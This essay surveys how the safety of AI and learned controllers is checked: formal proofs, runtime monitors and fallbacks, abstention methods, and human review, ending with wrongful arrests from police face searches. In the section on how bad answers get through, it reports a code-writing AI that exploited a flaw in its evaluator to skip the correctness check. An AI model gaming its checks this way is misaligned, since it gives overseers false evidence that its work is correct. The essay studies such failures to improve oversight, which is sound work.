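The kernel checks that the formal theorem follows from its stated assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one the paper claims to prove. In Lean's whole numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 because they don't include negative numbers. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may therefore be much easier to prove than the one its author intended. Reading one statement carefully is far less work than reading a long proof. The kernel also can't determine whether a result is new or interesting. For the other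 400 or so papers, readers have to check the arguments themselves.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a network to supply such evidence with every answer. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the network should answer 6 and give two integer multipliers, here −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum equals 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the network answered 3, it would fail the check because no integer multipliers make the sum equal 3.

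A network that scores 99 percent on a test gives no sign of which answers are wrong, whereas this checker rejects every wrong answer, even from a network designed to deceive it. It also rejects right answers that the network fails to prove. When the team trained the network on examples of accepted proofs, the checker accepted its answers only about 60 percent of the time, although nearly all of them were correct. Adding the intermediate steps to the training examples raised this to 96 percent. The theory also covers checkers that use several rounds of questions, but somebody has to design a checker for each task.

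### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Its framework uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system, or a particular action, meets the specification according to the world model. For a grid, the certificate might show that a plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout under any weather in a stated range.

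Critics object that nobody can verify the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the world would require far more detailed models and measurements than anyone has. No model of the human body is good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Gopinath favours checking proofs while systems run, but accepts that engineers would separately have to show that the mathematical model matches the system's real effects.

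Supporters reply that a world model can be useful without being complete, just as engineers can design sound bridges without modelling every grain of the concrete. The model can include a range of possibilities where knowledge is poor, so that the proof covers all of them. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple fallback when they disagree.

This reply is convincing for power grids and machinery, where people know the main equations and can add a margin for the rest. It is much less convincing for a system that talks to people or designs organisms. If the model allows for everything that might happen in those settings, the verifier will approve almost nothing. Noticing a wrong prediction also helps only if the first mistake does not cause the disaster.

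The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding work on the proposal through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The original plan combined tools for writing world models and checking proofs, AI systems that would use those tools, and trials in fields such as telecommunications and supply chains. By late 2025 the programme had shifted its focus towards the tools. That seems sensible, because general-purpose models were quickly getting better at writing proofs, but there were still few good ways to build and test world models.

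### How bad answers get through

A checker can pass a bad answer because the specification leaves something out. In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) list 14 kinds of requirement for switching plans. Grid optimisers can handle four directly, including line and voltage limits. The other ten include short-circuit currents, the stability of the whole system, the order of switching and whether staff are available to do it. In a simulated half-day, their optimiser proposed 76 switching actions, which they expected operators to reject. Keeping one configuration for the last seven hours would have raised the cost by at most 0.5 percent, but the optimiser's instructions did not favour doing so.

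Omissions from a specification can be much more serious than extra work. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that an expert panel found several causes for the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, including the system's inability to control excessive voltage. A check of line loads alone would not have covered excessive voltage. People tend to write specifications from the failures they have already seen, and ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators that published the findings, called this blackout the first of its kind.

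The simulator may also be wrong. A quarter of the plans that Westerbeck and colleagues tested in full had looked like improvements in the simplified model, but the full model showed that they did not reduce the overloads or that they overloaded more lines. Full models have errors too. In August 1996, growing power swings broke up the western North American grid and cut off millions of customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt simulated the event with the industry's standard model in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), and the simulated swings died away. They had to correct the model before it reproduced what had happened.

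Finally, a system may learn to pass the check without doing the task. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which writes code for graphics processors, had made some calculations 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that some of the code was not faster. The company acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation program that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

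A wide search will find a checker's mistakes even without any intention to cheat. Suppose a checker wrongly passes only one bad plan in 100,000. That works very well for an engineer who submits ten plans a day. But if a program searches a million bad plans and two good ones, the checker will approve about ten bad plans as well as the two good ones, so most of the approved plans will be bad. A more capable system searches more widely, so it needs a more accurate checker.

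One defence is to check plans with a calculation that the search doesn't use, as the full power-flow calculation checks plans found with the simplified model. Westerbeck and colleagues suggest feeding the results of the full calculation back into the search, so that less time is wasted on plans that are bound to fail. But the search would then also start to favour plans that score well because of errors in the full model, and the operator would need another independent check.

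## Limiting what the system can do in operation

Grid planners have half an hour to test a switching plan, but a system that steers a car or an aircraft acts many times a second. Engineers usually have no specification of the right command at each moment, but they can still check the weaker condition that an accident would remain avoidable after the command.

### Handing over while there is still time

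Lui Sha's 2001 paper describes the *Simplex* design, in which a complex, unverified controller works alongside a simple, verified one. A *safety monitor*, also simple and verified, predicts the state that each of the complex controller's commands would lead to. If the simple controller could still keep the system within its limits from that state, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it and the simple controller, called the fallback, takes over. In a thesis on the design, Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

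Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that there is no need to establish whether a command is correct, as long as the system can recover from the resulting state. The Boeing 777 uses this idea with ordinary software. Its normal flight-control program is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary program uses simpler rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal program is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary program can handle.

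Suppose a learned controller fills a water tank whose level must never exceed 10 m. The inflow can raise the level by 0.5 m a minute, and the inlet valve takes 3 minutes to close. The fallback closes the valve. In the worst case, water keeps flowing at the full rate until the valve is shut, which adds 1.5 m. The fallback must therefore take over by 8.5 m. At 8.6 m it could be too late, even though the level is still 1.4 m below the limit.

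In general, the fallback must take over when the sensor reads

*L* − *q*(*T* + *d*) − *e*,

where *L* is the limit, *q* the fastest possible rise, *T* the closing time, *d* the time between checks and *e* the most by which the sensor can read too low.

| Conditions | Takeover reading |
|---|---|
| Exact sensor, 3-minute valve, continuous checks | 8.5 m |
| Sensor may read 0.2 m too low | 8.3 m |
| Valve takes 4 minutes | 8.0 m |
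| Monitor checks once a minute | 8.0 m |
| All three problems | 7.3 m |

If rust slows the valve to 4 minutes and nobody changes the setting from 8.5 m, the water can reach 10.5 m even though the monitor works exactly as its makers proved it would.

Sha says engineers must also verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the design accounts for. For example, a crash in the learned controller must not freeze the computer that closes the valve.

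### Blocking an action or correcting it

A *shield* lets the learned controller choose its actions but blocks unsafe ones. It allows an action only if recovery is possible from every state the action could lead to, under any disturbance in a stated range. Suppose the tank's controller decides once a minute whether to leave the valve open or start closing it. At 8.2 m, another minute with the valve open could raise the level to 8.7 m, which is too high to recover from, so the shield blocks that choice. At 7.9 m, the level could reach only 8.4 m, which is still recoverable, so the controller may choose either action.

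A *control barrier function* allows finer corrections. It is a number *h* that is positive when the system is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. At each step, the filter requires

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(now),

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and it chooses the action closest to the controller's proposal that meets this condition. With γ at 0.2, a single step can use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin, so *h* never falls below zero.

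Suppose the tank also has a small valve that adjusts the inflow instantly, and *h* is 8.5 m minus the level. The 8.5 m limit is low enough that the main valve can still protect the tank if the small one sticks. At 8.0 m, *h* is 0.5 m, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 m in the next minute. If the controller proposes a rise of 0.3 m, the filter reduces it to 0.1 m. If it proposes 0.05 m, the filter changes nothing. Below 6 m, even the full inflow meets the condition.

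A filter can make every action meet its safety condition without making the system safer. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated traffic of about 65 delivery drones, each with a learned controller that could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Errors in satellite navigation made other drones appear farther away than they were. The filter checked each action against the most dangerous positions consistent with the readings and replaced any action that broke the condition, but drones came within 100 m of each other about as often as before. Zongo and Wei explain that the filter looked only one second ahead, so it disrupted longer manoeuvres the controller had learned.

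Zongo and Wei then stopped filtering the controller's actions and instead gave it the pessimistic positions as input. Near-collisions fell by 90 percent, from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated run. When navigation was accurate, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, which could be partly chance. Correcting the inputs also means losing the proof of safety, because safety again depends on an unverified controller. Zongo and Wei suggest that regulators who require a proof may still prefer to filter actions. But such a proof would cover only traffic that behaves as the filter predicts, and this filter predicted that the other drones would hold their speed.

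### Fighter jets and data centres

The best-established monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides human pilots. The US Air Force has used it since 2014. It compares a fighter's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a warning, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a 5 g climb and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn and was less than four seconds from death when the system recovered the jet.

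The system's designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. It therefore waits until the last moment to intervene, which leaves pilots free to fly low. Shapiro reports that it made 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain and says the system can prevent 98 percent of them. Both organisations helped to develop it, but other forces evidently find the record convincing. Israel will soon fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), and the US Navy is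 about to fit it to two of its carrier jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS…*.

Auto GCAS takes full control from the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler filter, based on control barrier functions, that shares control with the pilot. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest margin *h* to any limit during it. The backup's share of control is e^(−β*h*), where β sets how early the filter intervenes. If β is 1, the backup has 5 percent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1 and all of it at zero.

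In September 2024, the team tested the filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed out of the forbidden airspace and within its altitude limits, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the filter's model represents. The filter treats commands from a pilot and a learned controller alike, so these flights are good evidence for both uses, although a learned controller might issue combinations of commands that no pilot would.

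DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in 2024 that learned controllers had flown the same aircraft on 21 test flights, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. Pilots on board could switch the controllers off but did not need to during the dogfights, according to the agency.

A controller that keeps learning in flight can treat the filter's corrections as its own errors and push harder against them. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this in a drone controller by removing the filter's effect from the error that the learned part is adjusted to reduce.

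Google reported in 2018 that a learned system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system chose new settings within limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the settings against its own limits, and operators could return to the old control rules at any time. Google estimated that the system saved about 30 percent of energy on average. Cooling is an easier case than flight, because temperatures usually change slowly and the old rules provide a fallback that already works.

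### Deciding when to abstain

A monitor that tracks only the distance to a limit may not detect that a controller is operating in conditions it was not built for. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) therefore added a second trigger to Simplex that can hand control to the fallback when an uncertainty monitor detects a problem. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to report "unknown" when their operating assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not rely on a guess.

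The network's own confidence is a poor basis for this decision. A network trained to tell bears from dogs typically divides 100 percent of its confidence between the two, even if the picture shows a bicycle. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions missing from its training data. They cite research showing that uncertainty estimates, which matter most under distribution shift, also get worse under it.

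Engineers can measure how unfamiliar an input is. One method records the numbers that a network's inner layers produce for each training image, then measures how far a new image's numbers are from the closest recorded set. Engineers might set a threshold that 99 percent of familiar images pass. At ten images a second, the other 1 percent would cause a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would prevent most of these but delay the response to a real problem. The network may also get an unfamiliar image right, and it can make mistakes on familiar images too.

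*Conformal prediction*, which some verification tools also rely on, uses past errors to guarantee how often new errors will stay within a limit. Suppose a network reads the tank's level from a camera. An engineer collects 99 pictures that the network was not trained on, measures the true level for each and ranks the network's errors by size. If a new picture comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors. If that error is 0.2 m, a range of 0.2 m on either side of the network's reading will contain the true level at least 90 percent of the time.

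With *n* pictures and an acceptable miss rate α, the engineer uses the error at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds for any network, though an inaccurate one will produce wide ranges. One miss in ten is far too many for a safety monitor, and a rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 pictures.

To decide when to abstain, the system needs ranges that vary from picture to picture. The engineer can divide each error by the network's estimate of its uncertainty before ranking the results, which gives wider ranges for pictures where that estimate is higher. The fallback could then take over whenever the range extends more than 0.5 m from the reading. But the guarantee covers all pictures together, so the miss rate could still be above 10 percent among those the system does not abstain on.

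The guarantee also requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the old pictures and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose 5 percent of the engineer's pictures show the tank at night, and the range misses the true level in 8 percent of daytime pictures and 48 percent of night pictures. The overall miss rate is then 10 percent, as intended. If half the pictures in winter show the tank at night, the miss rate rises to 28 percent, and the engineer cannot tell this from the ranges.

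*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this method to warn test pilots of danger ahead, with simulated flights as the past examples. Test flights are needed partly because nobody knows exactly how the aircraft will behave. If it behaves in a way the simulator does not allow for, the warnings may be badly calibrated.

### What caution costs

A monitor that takes over at 8.5 m leaves 15 percent of the tank unused, and the one that allows for all three problems leaves 27 percent. A company that bought the learned controller to make full use of the tank might gain very little. A better fallback, such as a valve that closes in one minute, would recover some of that space by raising the takeover point from 8.5 to 9.5 m. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design fallbacks to make the safe operating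 region as large as possible and to recover within a deadline.

Safety limits can be more disruptive in driverless cars. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a simple laser-based detector stops the car if the learned system misses an obstacle. Engineers can prove that the detector will find any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. But it cannot identify lanes, so it can also stop the car because of a vehicle parked in the next lane.

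Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the monitor use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the car eases off the throttle instead of braking to a stop. The team simulated each design ten times with an obstacle in the car's own lane and ten times with one in the next lane. In every run, they made the learned system miss the obstacle.

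| Design | Crashes, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The new design recovered most of the lost routes, though completed routes took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. When an obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car still stopped every time and never finished. To address this, a second part of the design gives the learned planner the obstacle's position and lets it generate another path before the monitor brakes. With this addition, the car completed 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulator.

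Ten crash-free runs rule out only crash rates above about 26 percent, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The proof assumes that sensors work and obstacles do not move towards the car. It also requires any learned output the monitor uses to be independent of the obstacle detector. But in the test, a single network produced both the learned output and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data, so fog might spoil both at once.

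Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design, Synergistic Simplex, is riskier than Perception Simplex when both outputs are wrong. They call the difference marginal, but it could be large. Suppose a lane error causes a crash 20 percent of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90 percent of the time unless the monitor catches it, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. If both outputs are wrong, the chance of a crash is 20 percent with Perception Simplex, 56 percent with Synergistic Simplex and 92 percent with no monitor. The new design is worthwhile only if such double failures are rare, and ten runs with a fault in only one output can't show that they are.

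### Why the method hardly fits an arrest

Monitors of this kind have mostly enforced physical limits, such as keeping a vehicle on the road and preventing collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends them to check whether a vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining budget. This goal is broader, but a computer can still measure the relevant quantities and predict how they will change.

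No instrument measures how close an officer is to arresting the wrong person. The harm begins with the arrest itself, so policing has no equivalent of the 8.5 m mark, where a fallback can still prevent harm. No fallback is safe in every case, because letting a suspect go protects an innocent person but may endanger a victim if the suspect is guilty.

A police force can set automatic limits on face searches, such as rejecting blurred images or blocking the use of an out-of-date watchlist. These limits would prevent some bad searches, but an officer would still have to judge whether anyone on the candidate list is the person in the picture.

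## Human supervisors of a system more accurate than they are

British police rely on officers to catch the mistakes of a face-search algorithm, and courts let judges depart from risk scores. Such human checks can easily make the results worse when the supervisor is less accurate than the system.

### When a human check lowers the error rate

Suppose a system gives 10,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 100 are wrong. A supervisor reviews them all, corrects half of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 percent of the correct answers. The review fixes 50 answers but introduces 198 new errors, raising the error rate from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent.

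In general, if the system errs at a rate *e*, and the supervisor catches a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its correct answers, the joint error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

A supervisor's review lowers the error rate only if the supervisor catches more errors than they overturn correct answers. If the system's error rate is *e*, and the supervisor catches a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *w* of the correct answers, then *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. For example, if the system errs 1 percent of the time and the supervisor catches half the errors, the supervisor must overturn fewer than about 1 in 200 correct answers.

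| System's error rate | Joint error rate with this supervisor |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% |

A supervisor who improves the results of a weak system can make those of a strong one worse. For example, an organisation might replace a system that has a 5 percent error rate with one that has a 0.1 percent error rate, but keep the old review. If the joint error rate is then 2 percent, the supervisor is causing nearly all of the remaining errors.

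The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In the first example, the supervisor spoils about four correct answers for each wrong one fixed, so the review is still worthwhile if the system's errors do more than about four times as much harm as the supervisor's. This may well be true of face searches, because an officer who wrongly accepts a candidate may jail an innocent person, while one who wrongly rejects a candidate loses a lead.

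The error rate that matters is the rate among the answers the supervisor sees. Most of the live camera alerts an officer reviews may be false, which would give the officer many errors to catch.

An organisation can test its review by sampling the answers that supervisors changed and checking which version was right. If fewer than half of the changes were improvements, the review is adding errors. In the first example, only one change in five was an improvement.

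### What experiments have found

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. When people were better than the machine, adding it improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the machine was better, adding people worsened its results by 0.54 standard deviations.

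In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time and the machine 73 percent, but people with the machine's advice reached only 69 percent. In another, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the machine 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

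The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when machines were much weaker than they are now. That probably makes the result more relevant, because machines now outperform people at more tasks. A more serious limitation is that in nearly all the experiments the machine gave advice and a person made the final decision, so they provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used differences between bail judges to estimate the effect of overriding an algorithm's risk scores, including in cases where the outcome was not observed. When overriding the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked,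 and to react less to striking but uninformative events.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the system would need a lot of data to identify them. Even if every outcome were known, the court would need about 200 overrides from each judge to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing one whose overrides are right 60 percent of the time from one who is guessing.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that seeing the risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in the Dane County trial. Little was lost as a result, because the trial used a weaker algorithm whose recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge.

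People can also give too little weight to an accurate machine's predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists predictions that were more accurate than most of them were on their own. The radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to assign each case to either the machine or a radiologist than to have a radiologist decide with the machine's help.

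### Comparing faces

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on a task very similar to a police search. Participants looked at candidate lists from software that screens passport applications and decided whether any of the faces belonged to the applicant. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, so practice alone had not helped. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate.

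Face recognition software picks the most similar faces in a large database, which makes its results hard to check because even the wrong candidates look like the person being searched for.

In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested whether the best people and the best algorithms could improve on each other. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs on a scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person. The researchers scored each participant by the chance that they would rate a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair. The median was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for forensic examiners, and the best algorithm scored 0.96.

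They then averaged each examiner's ratings with that algorithm's. The median score of these combinations was 1.0, which means perfect separation of the pairs, and was higher than the median for two examiners combined. Although the examiners were slightly less accurate than the algorithm, adding their ratings improved its results.

The examiners never saw the algorithm's ratings, so its mistakes could not influence them. Neither rating could override the other, and when one was mildly wrong and the other firmly right, their average was right. The test was small, with only twenty pairs, and the examiners had up to three months to complete it. An ordinary officer works in nearly the opposite conditions, glancing at a candidate list that displays the algorithm's scores.

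### Why supervisors miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that usually warned them of important events but sometimes missed one. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it missed, while those without it noticed 97 percent of the same events.

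Experience only partly protects people from following a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82 to about 45 percent.

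Rare errors are also harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did. A supervisor who reviews 50 answers a day will encounter an error about every two days if the system errs once in 100 answers, and about every 200 working days if it errs once in 10,000. So making a system more accurate can lower the share of its errors that a supervisor catches.

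Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in her 1983 paper on industrial process control, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, while their successors may never acquire them. The arrangement can therefore look safer in its first years than it will be later.

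Recent evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Still, a drop of about a fifth within months is worrying, because these doctors' job includes noticing what the software misses.

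### What happened to the checks in British policing

The government has relied heavily on human review to answer concerns about biased face searches. Its *Summary* of the Cognitec test reports that police are confident their training and working practices protect the public from the bias. A letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights records that the policing minister, Jones, made a similar argument, stressing manual safeguards and the fact that algorithms do not make decisions. Jones also said an inspection would look at whether face searches had led to wrongful arrests.

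His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published the results in November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some did not make enough enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

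These are failures of the second check, by the investigating officer. An officer who believes the match is evidence has no reason to look for evidence against it, so in effect the only human check is by the person who ran the search. The inspectors found problems with that check too, including unsuitable images.

Even occasional failures matter because there are so many searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. Somebody therefore had to judge the results of about 216,000 searches. If investigators wrongly acted on 1 in 1,000 of them, about 216 people a year would be affected.

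Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told reporters that police were not logging their use of face searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. If that is right, the small number of bad cases that inspectors found is weak evidence that there are few, because nobody can calculate the real number without good records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, a separate regulator that enforces data protection law, audited a sample of forces and found gaps in senior oversight and training, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Forces had also been under pressure to search more. In 2025 the police inspectorate itself urged them to make full use of the technology, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports.

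### Wrongful arrests in the United States

In 2023, police arrested a Florida man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. He is suing the local police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, according to *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (Minor, 2026). In another Jacksonville case, Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that a North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail for a crime he did not commit.

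McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, says that Jacksonville police treated facial recognition candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, blames both the technology and a lack of investigative rigour.

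New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a facial recognition search, although the evidence against the match was easy to see. Williams told The Chief that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6 inches (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*).

CBS News counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. This is probably an undercount, because a suspect may never learn that police ran a search. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many American arrests begin with such a search.

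The cases show why a second look at the photographs is a poor safeguard. Suppose a candidate resembles the person in the picture so closely that only one photograph in 100,000 would match as well. A database of 19 million photographs would still contain about 190 such matches. The algorithm finds these faces, and an officer who compares them will see the same resemblance, as will a witness who picks the candidate out of a line-up. All three judgements rest on the same likeness, so they don't independently confirm the identification.

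### What the law requires, and whether it helps

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

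For remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the uses in which a mistake does the most harm.

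Suppose a police force has 1,000 candidates, half of them wrong, and each reviewer catches half the wrong ones and rejects 2 percent of the right ones. One reviewer lets 250 wrong candidates through. Adding a second, independent reviewer cuts that to 125, while the number of right candidates rejected rises only from 10 to about 20. But if the second reviewer repeats the first one's verdict half the time, about 188 wrong candidates get through. The rule's requirement that reviewers work separately is therefore essential. The British arrangement is weaker in this respect, because the investigating officer receives only candidates that a colleague has already passed.

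In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that most ask people to do something they cannot do. Telling supervisors about automation bias does not remove it. Green also objects that these policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because buyers can point to the human check, and that supervisors take the blame when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public gives its views.

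Some people defend human decisions on grounds of accountability rather than accuracy. A judge or officer can give reasons, answer questions in court and face discipline, while an algorithm can do none of these. People harmed by a decision also need someone with the power to change it. On this view, a somewhat higher error rate may be acceptable if it keeps responsibility with a person.

This is a good reason to make a person responsible, but only a weak reason to have that person review every answer. A supervisor who approves everything in a few seconds is responsible in name only. Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on face recognition, told reporters that UK law requires human scrutiny to be meaningful, but the inspectors' report gives examples of investigators accepting the computer's suggestion without question.

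An appeal is also a better check than a routine review, because the people who appeal are more likely to have suffered an error. In the earlier example of a system with 100 errors in 10,000 answers, suppose half of the people with wrong answers appeal, along with 1 percent of the rest. The same supervisor now sees 149 cases, a third of them wrong, and corrects 25 errors while introducing 2 new ones. The total falls from 100 errors to 77, whereas reviewing every answer raised it to 248. Appellants can also bring new evidence, such as proof that they were 300 miles away. However, an appeal comes too late to undo a night in a cell, and someone who doesn't know about the face search can't challenge it.

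### Arrangements that work better

One improvement is to have supervisors form a judgement before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of presenting a machine's advice. Making people decide first or wait for the advice led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions than explaining the advice did, but people liked these two methods least. In a face search, an officer could write down the suspect's height, build and distinguishing marks before running the search, then compare the candidates in random order with the scores hidden.

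Police can also require evidence that does not depend on the face. Detroit agreed to this in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that followed one. Suppose a candidate who has passed review has a 50 percent chance of being the right person, and phone records would place 90 percent of culprits and 5 percent of innocent lookalikes near the crime. If the records place the candidate there, the chance rises to about 95 percent. A line-up adds far less, because a witness is nearly as likely to pick a lookalike as the culprit.

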